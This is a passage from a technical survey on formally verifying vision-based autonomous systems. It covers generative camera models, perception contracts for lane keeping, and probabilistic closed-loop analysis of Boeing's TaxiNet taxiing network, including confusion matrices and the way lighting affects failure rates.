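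The first stage took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each value of µ. The second took 76 seconds per cube on average, so checking all 4,096 cubes one after another would take about 86 hours. The controller passed, but it only had to keep the aircraft from reaching one particular combination of position, altitude and pitch for 20 steps of a tenth of a second, during which the aircraft flies 50 metres. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their method cannot yet represent image noise or scenes with curves, and that it needs more computation as the number of pixels rises. Their runway has no weather, shadows or tyre marks, so each state produces one image.

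Habeeb and co-authors (2023) allow richer scenes, as the survey by Mitra and colleagues explains. They build the surroundings from triangles, as computer games do, and model the camera separately, so that either can change without the other. Their method works because a digital image doesn't change with every tiny camera movement. Suppose a vertical edge stands 10 metres away and the camera has a focal length of 400 pixels. The edge moves to the next column of pixels only when the camera has moved sideways by 10/400 metres, or 2.5 centimetres. All camera positions between two such jumps give the same image of that edge. Habeeb and co-authors call a set of positions with identical images an image-invariant region.

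Every position in a region gives the network the same input, so the analysis runs the network once per region and applies the resulting command to the whole region, without any network verifier. The analysis takes longer when there are more regions. Each edge in the scene adds boundaries, and doubling the resolution halves the distance between them. Scenes with up to 800 triangle edges took about an hour. A later version groups similar images into an "interval image", which gives a range of values for each pixel. According to Mitra and colleagues, this version scales substantially better, but it has to account for every image within those ranges, including combinations of pixel values that no position produces.

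*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) continue the work on geometric models. The second paper is about estimating a camera's position and orientation.

### Another network, or people, as the reference

Generators and camera models start from the state and produce an image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the image and let a second network decide what it shows. Suppose that a driving network must slow the car whenever a stop sign is in view. They train a separate specification network to detect stop signs, and require for every image i that

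Ref(i) = "yes" ⇒ N(i) = "decelerate"

Both sides are now network outputs, so existing verifiers can check the formula. Cheng and colleagues' detector for bends was similar, but it took the internal values of the network under test as input, whereas Ref takes the image itself. Xie and colleagues recommend training Ref on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could publish such networks as official references.

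As with the bend detector, a proof does not cover the signs that Ref misses. Images that Ref wrongly takes for stop signs can also produce false counterexamples, and a verifier that searches all pixel values is likely to find many such images. Xie and colleagues propose restricting the search to images that a second network recognises as plausible, but that network's errors also become part of the specification.

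Even if Ref is good enough to define correctness, it could be unsuitable for use in the car because it is too slow or does only this one task. But the verifier has to analyse both networks together, so a reference much larger than the network under test would soon make the proof impractical.

Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and co-authors base their requirements on human perception. If people still recognise an object after a change to the image, such as added blur or lower brightness, a network should too. This gives an empirical basis for choosing ε, the size of the permitted change, which robustness checks usually leave to the verifier. The approach suits pedestrian detection, where no formula defines the object but people largely agree on what they see. It is less useful for lane keeping, because people can't tell from a photograph whether the car is 30 or 40 centimetres from the lane centre. It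 also needs original images whose content is known, so it extends a labelled test set but doesn't describe all the scenes a car may meet.

### What connects the model to the real camera

Cai and colleagues say plainly that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. The missing condition can be written down. Let C be the perception network and controller together, so that C turns an image into a command, and let Z be the set of latent values in the proof. The proof carries over to the real system if, for every state x in the verified set and every permitted environment e, there is some z in Z with

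C(G(x, z)) = C(camera(x, e))

The verification then covers every command that a real image can cause. The equations of motion must also be accurate. For a camera model such as the one in NNLander-VeriF, Z has a single element, so the one modelled image from a position must lead to the same command as every real image from that position.

The condition is easier to satisfy because it compares commands rather than pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) takes this approach and trains its replacement for the camera to match only what the controller responds to. A generator may then get the clouds wrong if they do not affect steering. However, a new perception network may respond to the clouds, so the match has to be checked again whenever the network changes.

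Recall, as Katz and colleagues measure it, is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two images with nearly identical pixels can still produce different commands. Verification would extend to real images if the verifier also covered every image within some distance ρ of a generated one, and every real image lay within ρ of a generated image for the same state. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with pixel noise as future work.

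Nobody can prove the condition because, like conformance, it depends on the camera function. Engineers can test it on photographs taken from known positions by searching for a z that reproduces the command. But they could use the same photographs to compare the network's estimate directly with the true position, as a perception contract requires. A generator therefore extends the check to positions between those photographed, if it interpolates correctly, but engineers still have to collect labelled photographs.

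Recent work models a wider range of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues treat light and weather as variable environmental factors and replace the camera with a generator whose latent variables represent them. A safety proof for the original system would cover every environmental condition e in E, but a proof for the system with the generator covers every latent value z in Z, and the two sets match only as well as the training data allow. Mitra and colleagues describe another approach, which starts from an ideal model of the sensor and learns from real data how actual readings deviate from it. Its developers plan to add a statistical bound on the learned part's error.

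Newer rendering methods reduce the gap for a particular place. A neural radiance field is a network that learns from photographs of a scene to render it from new positions. Mitra and colleagues report that one group uses such a model to predict the next camera image, so that a controller can check whether its next step is safe. The check does not yet include a bound on the rendering error. Also, a model built from photographs taken on a sunny day does not by itself show the place in fog.

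Tests on real photographs would turn the absolute guarantee into a probabilistic one. If engineers took 10,000 independent photographs in the conditions of use and found a matching z for every one, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images have no matching z. If the aircraft takes one image per second, and its images at each step follow the same distribution as the test photographs, the chance of meeting at least one such image in 20 seconds of taxiing would then be below about 0.6 percent. The proof would still hold for every run in which all images have a matching z.

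## Lane keeping: error limits learned from data

The proofs in the previous section all needed a model of the camera. A perception contract does not, because it only relates true states to the estimates that the rest of the system can tolerate. Whether the system can tolerate an estimate depends on more than the size of its error, as a small example shows.

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the lane centre, positive on one side and negative on the other. The car must stay within one metre of the centre, so the invariant is |x| ≤ 1. At each step, the controller removes half of the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong by e (which stands here for the error, not the environment), the next position is

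x(t+1) = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5(x − e)

This satisfies the invariant exactly when

x − 2 ≤ e ≤ x + 2

At the centre, the tolerable error runs from −2 to 2 metres. At the edge x = 1, it runs from −1 to 3 metres. The widest single limit that works everywhere is the overlap of the intervals at all positions, which runs from −1 to 1 metres and is half as wide as any one of them.

Suppose one network reports three times the car's true distance from the centre. At the edge its error is 2 metres, twice the single limit, but the car moves from x to −0.5x and so gets closer to the centre at every step. Another network places the car slightly on the wrong side of the line and reports −0.2x. At the edge its error is only −1.2 metres, but the car moves from 1 to 1.1 and leaves the permitted zone. An engineer who picked the network with the smaller error would pick the one that fails. The right limit depends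 on where the car is, and near an edge it allows larger overestimates of the distance than underestimates, because overestimating only makes the car turn back harder.

### Conformance and system correctness

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. In the example, M(x) contains every estimate from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2. The two premises of the assume-guarantee rule become conditions on M. Conformance means the network's estimate always lies in M(x), and system correctness means every estimate in M(x) keeps the next state in the invariant.

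Li and colleagues point out that enlarging M(x) makes it easier for a network to conform but harder to prove the controller safe. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible estimate, but the controller cannot be safe for all of them. The safety proof is easiest when M(x) contains only the true value, but then no real network conforms.

The contract treats the camera and the network as one component. Hsieh (2023) justifies this choice in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* by noting that engineers then deal with two numbers instead of an image, and that the correct answer is unambiguous because a car has a definite distance from the lane centre.

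For the one-dimensional car, solving an inequality gives the largest possible contract. For a real car, the set of all tolerable pairs involves the sines and arctangents of the steering rule and the bicycle model, and Astorga and colleagues suspect that no simple formula describes it. They also doubt that people could write a smaller contract by hand, because that would require predicting the errors a network makes in each part of the lane. Researchers at the University of Illinois therefore developed two methods that construct a contract from the network's recorded errors.

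### Balls around the usual estimate

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) presented the earlier method in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They studied the lane-keeping car from the first section, an electric vehicle that uses the LaneNet network and is simulated in Gazebo. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre of a 4-metre-wide lane and headings up to 15 degrees either way, and divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 rectangular regions.

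In each region, a linear formula fitted to labelled images predicts LaneNet's usual estimate from the true distance and heading. If LaneNet tends to place the car 10 centimetres too far left in that region, the formula includes this bias. A solver then searched for the smallest deviation from this prediction that would make the controller break the invariant from some state in the region. M(x) is a ball centred on the predicted estimate, with a radius just below that deviation.

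System correctness holds by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also checked it on the controller's C code with CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, because code can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the code computes the arctangent with a library function that avoids a division by zero.

They could only measure conformance. In each region, they drew at least 300 simulated images and counted the share p̂ of estimates inside the ball, which they call precision. For N independent images, the true share p satisfies

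p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 300 images and δ = 0.1, this means subtracting 6.2 percentage points. Subtracting only one point would take about 11,500 images per region.

With 160 regions, several had a measured precision above 90 percent. Smaller regions do better partly because the state that tolerates the least error limits the radius for its whole region. But 90 percent is low for a controller that acts ten times a second. Even at 99 percent, an estimate would fall outside its ball every ten seconds on average. This would not necessarily push the car out of its lane, but the proof does not cover what happens afterward. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe, because the images came from a uniform distribution over states and a moving car does not visit all states equally often.

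### Relaxing the invariant near the lane centre

Precision was close to zero where the car was in the middle of the lane and pointed straight ahead, although no state is safer. The invariant caused this. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the tracking error

V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²)

with d in metres and ψ in radians, never increase from one step to the next. For the one-dimensional car, the same rule is |x(t+1)| ≤ |x(t)|, and the tolerable errors become

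x − 2|x| ≤ e ≤ x + 2|x|

At the edge, this rule still allows errors from −1 to 3 metres. One centimetre from the centre, it allows −1 to 3 centimetres, and at the centre it allows none. Hsieh and colleagues replaced the rule with a fixed limit, V ≤ 1.27, and the gap in the middle disappeared. Precision stayed low in states where the car was far from the centre and pointed further outwards, which really are dangerous.

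The relaxed rule of Astorga and colleagues, which requires progress only away from the centre, is

V(next) ≤ max(V(now), ρ)

The relaxed rule is the same as the strict rule when ρ = 0, and most of the experiments used ρ = 1. For the one-dimensional car, ρ = 0.5 would allow errors from −1 to 1 metre at the centre and leave the limits at the edge unchanged. The relaxed rule still keeps the car in its lane, because V can never exceed the larger of ρ and its starting value. A car that starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre and 15 degrees off course has a V of at most 1.23, so it stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, inside the lane boundary at 2 metres. But the proof no longer shows that the car settles on the centre line. With ρ = 1, it may drift up to a metre to either side.

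### A decision tree and a solver

Astorga and colleagues prove a version of the assume-guarantee rule. They assume that their model allows everything the real car and road can do, and that the controller keeps an invariant in this model when perception is perfect. Each pair in the contract must also preserve the invariant from every model state that satisfies it and has the pair's true distance and heading. Many states can share the same distance and heading because the car's speed, for example, can vary. A pair therefore belongs in the contract only if the car can tolerate it at every speed in the model. If the network also conforms to the contract in every state the real system can reach, the car is safe.

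To find such a contract, the researchers start with images for which they know the true distance and heading. They run the network on each one and use a solver to check whether its estimate would preserve the invariant. This gives a list of good and bad pairs. The contract must include all the good ones, and it must exclude every dangerous pair, including those that appear in no image. The search then repeats three steps:

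1. A learning program builds a decision tree, a series of nested yes-or-no questions, that separates the good pairs from the bad ones without a single mistake. Each question compares a sum or difference of true and estimated values with a constant.
2. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant from some state.
3. If Gurobi finds one, the researchers' program adds it to the bad pairs and the learner builds a new tree. If there is none, the tree is the contract.

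For the one-dimensional car, the first tree might accept every error between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. The solver would return the counterexample x = 1 and e = −1.5, which takes the car to 1.25. After more counterexamples near both edges, the learner has to test x as well as e, and the error limits then vary with the car's position.

### One contract in words

Astorga and colleagues print the contract for one region, in which the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points back towards it by about 6 to 9 degrees. With y and θ for the true position and heading, and d and ψ for the estimates, it reads:

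if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163
then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415
else θ + ψ < 0.132

In their coordinates, a perfect network outputs d = −y and ψ = −θ. The sum y + θ + d + ψ is therefore the distance error plus the heading error, and θ + ψ is the heading error. Positive errors make the controller steer further left, away from the centre.

The two errors are added together, with a metre and a radian counted equally. If the total is below 0.163, the estimate is acceptable when the heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). If the total is larger, it must stay below 0.415 and the car must be near the outer end of the region. This means more than about a metre from the centre, unless the heading estimate errs strongly to the safe side.

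The contract sets no limit on errors in the other direction. Such errors make the car turn too sharply towards the centre, but the steering angle cannot exceed 35 degrees and a step lasts a twentieth of a second. The car therefore moves at most about 10 centimetres sideways before the next image, and in this region it is at least 60 centimetres from the centre. This contract, which a program learned from LaneNet's errors, is lopsided in the same way as the one-dimensional example.

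Suppose the car is 0.9 metres left of the centre and points 0.13 radians towards it, and the network gets the heading right. An estimate that places the car a metre too far out satisfies the contract, but one that places it 40 centimetres too close to the centre violates it. The second estimate is still harmless, because at 2.8 metres per second the steering rule would bring the car about a centimetre closer to the centre. The contract only has to include the good training pairs and exclude the dangerous ones, so a harmless pair unlike any in the training data can satisfy or violate it. A network that violates the contract loses the guarantee, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

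### How many contracts the search found

For the lane tracker, Astorga and colleagues collected 24,144 pairs from simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and divided the states into 40 regions. The car drives either at 2.8 metres per second or at any speed between 2.5 and 3.0. They also collected 7,733 pairs for a farm robot, which has a different network and different equations of motion and drives at 0.2 metres per second between crop rows 76 centimetres apart.

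A region counts as safe if every training image in it leads to an estimate that preserves the invariant. In an unsafe region, the contract has to include only the pairs of true and estimated values whose estimate preserves the invariant. The trees used either the two errors alone or all four true and estimated values.

| System | Invariant | Speed (m/s) | Values in the tree | Contracts in safe regions | Contracts in unsafe regions |
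|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane tracker | strict | 2.8 | two errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Lane tracker | strict | 2.8 | all four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Lane tracker | relaxed | 2.8 | two errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Lane tracker | relaxed | 2.8 | all four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane tracker | relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | two errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Lane tracker | relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | all four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
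| Crop-row robot | relaxed | 0.2 | two errors | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Crop-row robot | relaxed | 0.2 | all four | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

Relaxing the invariant increased the number of safe regions from 22 to 30. It also made the search faster. With trees on the two errors, the average time per safe region fell from 577 to 72 seconds.

At a constant speed of 2.8, the search found contracts for 26 of the 30 safe regions. (The paper's text gives 30 of 30, but its tables consistently give 26.) The search probably missed contracts that exist for the other four, because it found one for each of the 30 regions over speeds from 2.5 to 3.0, and a contract that holds at every speed in that range also holds at 2.8.

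To test the contracts on new images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds for the lane tracker and 400 of 10 seconds for the robot. They counted a pair as correctly classified if it both preserved the invariant and satisfied the contract, or did neither. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly classified 99.9 percent of the lane tracker's pairs in safe regions, and 80 percent (two errors) or 89 percent (all four values) in unsafe ones. For the robot, they correctly classified 100 percent in safe regions and 83 or 99 percent in unsafe ones.

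These percentages measure how often the contract correctly classifies a pair as harmless or dangerous, not how often the network conforms to the contract. A sound contract excludes every dangerous pair, so the only pairs it misclassifies are harmless ones that it also excludes. A network whose every estimate was dangerous would score 100 percent, because the contract would correctly exclude all of them. For a sound contract, the conformance rate is the reported percentage minus the percentage of pairs that break the invariant.

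Astorga and colleagues also ran the 2022 method on the lane tracker, with the relaxed invariant and constant speed. For this comparison, they drew the test images uniformly over positions and headings.

| | Contract, two errors | Contract, all four values | Balls (2022 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result, of 40 | 38 | 33 | 40 |
| Average time per region (s) | 93.7 | 97.6 | 5.3 |
| Good training pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
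| Good training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, worst unsafe region | 72.34% | 80.85% | 0% |

The balls do worse because they extend equally far in all directions. At the edge of the one-dimensional lane, where errors from −1 to 3 metres are tolerable, a ball around a usual error of zero can only cover −1 to 1. If the usual error is −0.9, the ball shrinks to a radius of 0.1, and if it is below −1, there is no ball. However, the 2022 method is almost 20 times faster, and a ball is easier to understand than a tree with four variables.

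### Why check the contract and not the car's position

Engineers who drive a car on an instrumented track, where they know the true state, could simply check that it stays in its lane. Serious failures are so rare that this takes a very long time. Hsieh's dissertation cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving to demonstrate the fatality rate of human drivers. A contract gives a result for every image instead. The 800 simulated drives lasted less than four and a half hours in total and produced at least 320,000 pairs to check. (Pairs from the same drive resemble each other, so they are worth less than 320,000 independent ones.)

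Checking the contract also reveals errors that happened to do no harm. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the rightmost of three lanes, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the estimate puts the car in the left one, and the controller keeps the car's heading when it should steer right. At low speed the car moves so little sideways before the next step that the invariant still holds, but at higher speed the same estimate leads the car to violate the invariant. Engineers who test at low speed and check only the lane position or the invariant will record a success. The pair of true state and estimate violates the contract at any speed, because the contract only includes pairs that are tolerable at all speeds in the model.

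Astorga and colleagues give wet roads as another example, but their experiments don't cover them. They used the plain bicycle model, which doesn't include skidding, so the learned contracts hold only for dry roads and a small range of speeds. Engineers who want a contract for wet roads have to add skidding to the model first, and the resulting contract will tolerate fewer errors.

### What remains unproved

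The lane tracker as a whole fails the conformance condition on the training images themselves. In 10 of the 40 regions, at least one image leads to an estimate that breaks even the relaxed invariant, and the permitted starting states include these regions. Astorga and colleagues say that the system is not safe with its current network. When the car is near the edge and points outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. The contracts therefore show where in the lane this network is good enough for this controller, but not that the car stays in its lane.

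The proofs of system correctness also have gaps. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so some of its counterexamples are false. The researchers rechecked the counterexamples with a second solver, Z3. When Gurobi produced only false ones, they accepted the contract without proof, as they acknowledge.

Tests are the only evidence of conformance, as Miao and colleagues also say of the earlier lane-keeping contracts, and every test image came from a simulator with clean markings and two kinds of light. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane keeping systems in production cars, lists worn markings, low contrast and bad weather as conditions that can degrade their perception. The true position is also unavailable on public roads. That study compares the car's lane-detection display with the confidence of a second, independent perception system observing the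 same road. This comparison can expose disagreements but cannot replace ground truth.

Later researchers have applied contracts to drones flying in formation and to aircraft landing. They have also inverted contracts for use in operation, where the estimate is known and the true state is not. Others also let the error limit vary with the state but derive it statistically. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns the errors on held-out data into a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. Earlier work of this kind let the limit vary with time. Letting it vary with the state instead gave tighter safety guarantees for the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification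 of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also automates the choice of regions, which Astorga and colleagues had fixed in advance as a grid. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to search for the division of the state space that gives the tightest limits.

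## Aircraft taxiing: from error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

Engineers can measure how often a network makes each kind of error and use those rates to compute the probability that the whole system fails. This is useful when the network sometimes violates its contract, as the lane tracker's did, because the contract then doesn't show how likely the car is to leave its lane. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, computed this probability for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway.

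The aircraft uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system from Boeing. TaxiNet takes a 360 × 200 pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. Engineers call these the cross-track error and the heading error, but "position" and "heading" are clearer names here because both quantities describe the aircraft's true state, not mistakes by the network. A controller uses the estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line.

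Boeing specified two safety properties based on the taxiway's dimensions. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it would leave the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, or it would be difficult to manoeuvre.

On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied with known positions and headings, TaxiNet's estimates are wrong by an average of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. Both averages are well inside the safety limits, but, as with the lane-keeping car, an average cannot establish safety. A proof over generated images, like the one by Katz and colleagues for a taxiing Cessna, would have to handle TaxiNet's 216,000 input values, whereas the network in their proof had 128.

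### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's position into five classes, each 3.2 metres wide, from far left to far right. They divide its heading into three classes (left, straight and right), each about 23 degrees wide. A separate failure state represents an aircraft beyond either limit. TaxiNet can never output this state, because its outputs are scaled to the permitted range.

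For every image, the researchers compare the true class with the class that contains TaxiNet's estimate. The counts form a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each true class, how often the network reported each possible class. This is the one for heading, with totals and percentages added:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
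| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row's total turns the table into probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021.

Overall, TaxiNet gets the heading class right in 7,775 of 11,108 images, or 70 percent. This figure depends on the mix of headings in the test set, where the aircraft points straight ahead in 63 percent of the images. The same network would be 96 percent accurate on a test set with only left-pointing aircraft and 52 percent accurate on one with only right-pointing aircraft. The rates within each row do not depend on this mix, which matters in a closed loop because the aircraft's movements determine how often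 each heading occurs.

The probabilities then replace the state estimator h in the loop equation. Let α(x, z) be the probability that the estimate is z when the true state is x. Light, weather and everything else in the environment no longer appear separately, because they are what makes the estimate vary. With a controller g and a plant f that also work on classes, the probability of moving from state x to state x′ in one step is

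P(x, x′) = sum of α(x, z) over all z for which f(x, g(z)) = x′

This defines a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. If the row p(0) lists the probability of starting in each state, then p(t) = p(0)·Pᵗ lists the probability of being in each state after t steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability that the chain reaches the failure state within a given number of steps.

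The size of the table depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, and to fill it the researchers only have to run TaxiNet on labelled images. If the network changes, they only have to make a new table. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for each query, even for the longest runs.

### A failure in two moves

A simplified aircraft model, with heading but no position, shows how to get a failure probability from the table. In this model, the controller turns the aircraft one heading class to the right when TaxiNet outputs "left", one class to the left when it outputs "right", and not at all when it outputs "straight".

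The aircraft starts straight. With probability 0.304, TaxiNet reports "left" and the controller turns the aircraft to the right. TaxiNet now reports "left" again with probability 211/1,972 = 0.107, and a second right turn takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The probability of failing in two moves is therefore

0.304 × 0.107 = 0.033

or 3.3 percent. The mirror-image failure, two wrong turns to the left, has probability zero in this model, because TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft that pointed left. After three moves the failure probability is 6.7 percent.

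Now suppose that Boeing could retrain the network in one of two ways. The first corrects all 744 images in which TaxiNet reports "straight" for an aircraft that points right. Accuracy rises from 70.0 to 76.7 percent, and the probability of failure within three moves falls from 6.7 to 5.4 percent. The second leaves those images alone and changes the 211 reports of "left" for right-pointing aircraft to "straight". These reports are still wrong, so accuracy stays at 70.0 percent, but the failure probability drops to zero. (A real aircraft that keeps pointing right would also drift sideways, which this example ignores.)

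Păsăreanu and colleagues report that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line. But TaxiNet makes this kind of error in heading on the 211 images, and these errors cause every failure in the simplified aircraft.

### What the model checker found

The full model tracks both position and heading, and the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities as curves without printing the values. The probabilities calculated from the model code in the extended version of *Closed-Loop Analysis*, for a run of three moves, are about 0.9 percent for leaving the taxiway and 1.7 percent for exceeding the heading limit.

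In this code, the aircraft can leave the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row. After one wrong estimate, three correct ones bring it back to the centre line.

Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that three moves are enough for a safety analysis because a separate planning layer divides the route into waypoints and the system only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. But a route has many such segments. If each carried an independent 0.9 percent risk of leaving the taxiway, the risk over 20 segments would be about 17 percent. This calculation also assumes that every segment starts on the centre line, whereas an aircraft that finishes one segment off centre starts the next one there.

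Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact figures, since the system was at an early stage. The confusion matrices showed that TaxiNet does best when the aircraft is on the centre line, probably because most of its training images were taken there. They also showed that it does better when the aircraft is heading left than when it is heading right, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted. Boeing began to retrain the network in response.

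The result is a probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, not a proof that it stays on. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this an "average-case" analysis. It averages over all the images that a state can produce, so a rare patch of glare that always misleads the network adds little to the failure probability, even if every aircraft that encounters it leaves the taxiway.

### Rejecting suspicious images

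The researchers also tested whether the aircraft would be safer if it ignored images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The check that identifies these images cannot use the true position, so the researchers used an earlier method to find patterns in the values of the network's later layers that tend to accompany an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern has eight conditions, including that a certain neuron's value is at most 3.31. If an image meets all the conditions of a pattern, it fails the check and the system takes another image. After a set number M of failures in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

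Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1 percent) pass the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues build new confusion matrices from these images alone, and TaxiNet is more accurate on them. With these matrices, the model code gives a probability of about 0.4 percent for leaving the taxiway within three moves and 0.8 percent for exceeding the heading limit, roughly half the earlier values.

The reported rate of handovers is very low, but in the model behind it, every new image passes with the same probability of 0.821, whatever happened to the one before. With M = 3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6 percent. If an image fails because the sun is low, the next image from the same spot will probably fail too. At the extreme, where all three images pass or fail together, the chance is 17.9 percent. Pilots would have to take over far more often than the model predicts, although a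 handover is much better than an undetected error.

### How certain the probabilities are

The entries in α are estimates from a finite number of images. For example, 211 of 1,972 images with the aircraft pointing right gives a probability of 10.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9.3 to 12.1 percent if the images are independent. The closed-loop result combines errors of this size from many entries.

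Păsăreanu and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a tool named FACT, which uses the counts in the confusion matrices to compute an interval that contains the system's failure probability with a chosen confidence. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent, the intervals for the shortest runs stay below 4 percent for leaving the taxiway and below 6 percent for exceeding the heading limit. The intervals are narrower with the image check. More images would narrow the intervals further, and the confusion matrices show which classes need more images most. However, FACT is much slower than PRISM and could not finish within two hours for longer runs.

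The intervals leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft was reported as pointing right, but the true probability of that error could still be as high as 0.14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An error rate that high would add only about 0.003 percentage points to the simplified aircraft's chance of failing in two moves. The addition would matter more for a network whose total failure probability is meant to be that small.

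The intervals apply only to conditions like those in the test images, and images from the same taxi run provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

### What 99.9 percent accuracy means in a closed loop

TaxiNet's 70 percent is low, so it is natural to ask how accurate a network has to be. Suppose a network is correct on 99.9 percent of images, and the camera takes 10 images a second. In 100 seconds it takes 1,000 images. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

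1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A requirement that the network never err would therefore fail in most runs of less than two minutes. But later images correct an isolated error, as they did for the lane-keeping car, so 63 percent is the probability of an error, not of an accident.

Suppose another network has the same accuracy but makes its errors in unbroken bursts of 100, perhaps because it fails wherever a building's shadow crosses the line. It then has one burst per 100,000 images on average, and the probability of an error in a 100-second run is only about 1 percent. But a burst lasts ten seconds, long enough for a taxiing aircraft that steers in the wrong direction to easily leave the taxiway. If errors were independent, 100 wrong images in a row would almost never happen.

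An accuracy of 99.9 percent describes both networks, and only a test on images in their recorded order can tell them apart.

### Errors that persist when it is dark

The Markov chain assumes that errors are independent given the true state, so each estimate is a new draw from that state's row of the table, whatever the previous estimates were. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images are representative, meaning that those for each state are drawn independently from the distribution of images an aircraft will meet in that state, and that this distribution does not change over time.

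The independence assumption fails because lighting affects accuracy, and an aircraft that taxis at night does so for the whole run. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and made a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading is 91.25 percent on the bright images and 53.87 percent on the dark ones. An overall accuracy of 70 percent implies that about 57 percent of the images are dark.

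When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as showing a left heading. It classified 499 dark images correctly and misclassified 621 as showing a left heading, so the incorrect left heading was its most common estimate in the dark.

Watson and colleagues then computed the probability that the aircraft violates either safety limit within 40 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90 percent probability, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining starts.

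| Light during the run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the earlier method, which mixes all the images in one table. Its result of 31 percent is close to the average over whole runs, which is about 33 percent if 57 percent of runs are dark. Mixing the images therefore barely changes the average here, but it hides that the aircraft is about 18 times as likely to leave the taxiway in a dark run as in a bright one. The risk per run would be 3 percent at an airport that used the system only in good light and 55 percent at one that used it at night.

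The failure probability also depends on where the aircraft starts. In bright light, it rises from 3.0 to 21.5 percent if the aircraft is most likely to start at the far right of the taxiway. This matters for a route with many segments, because a segment can begin wherever the last one ended.

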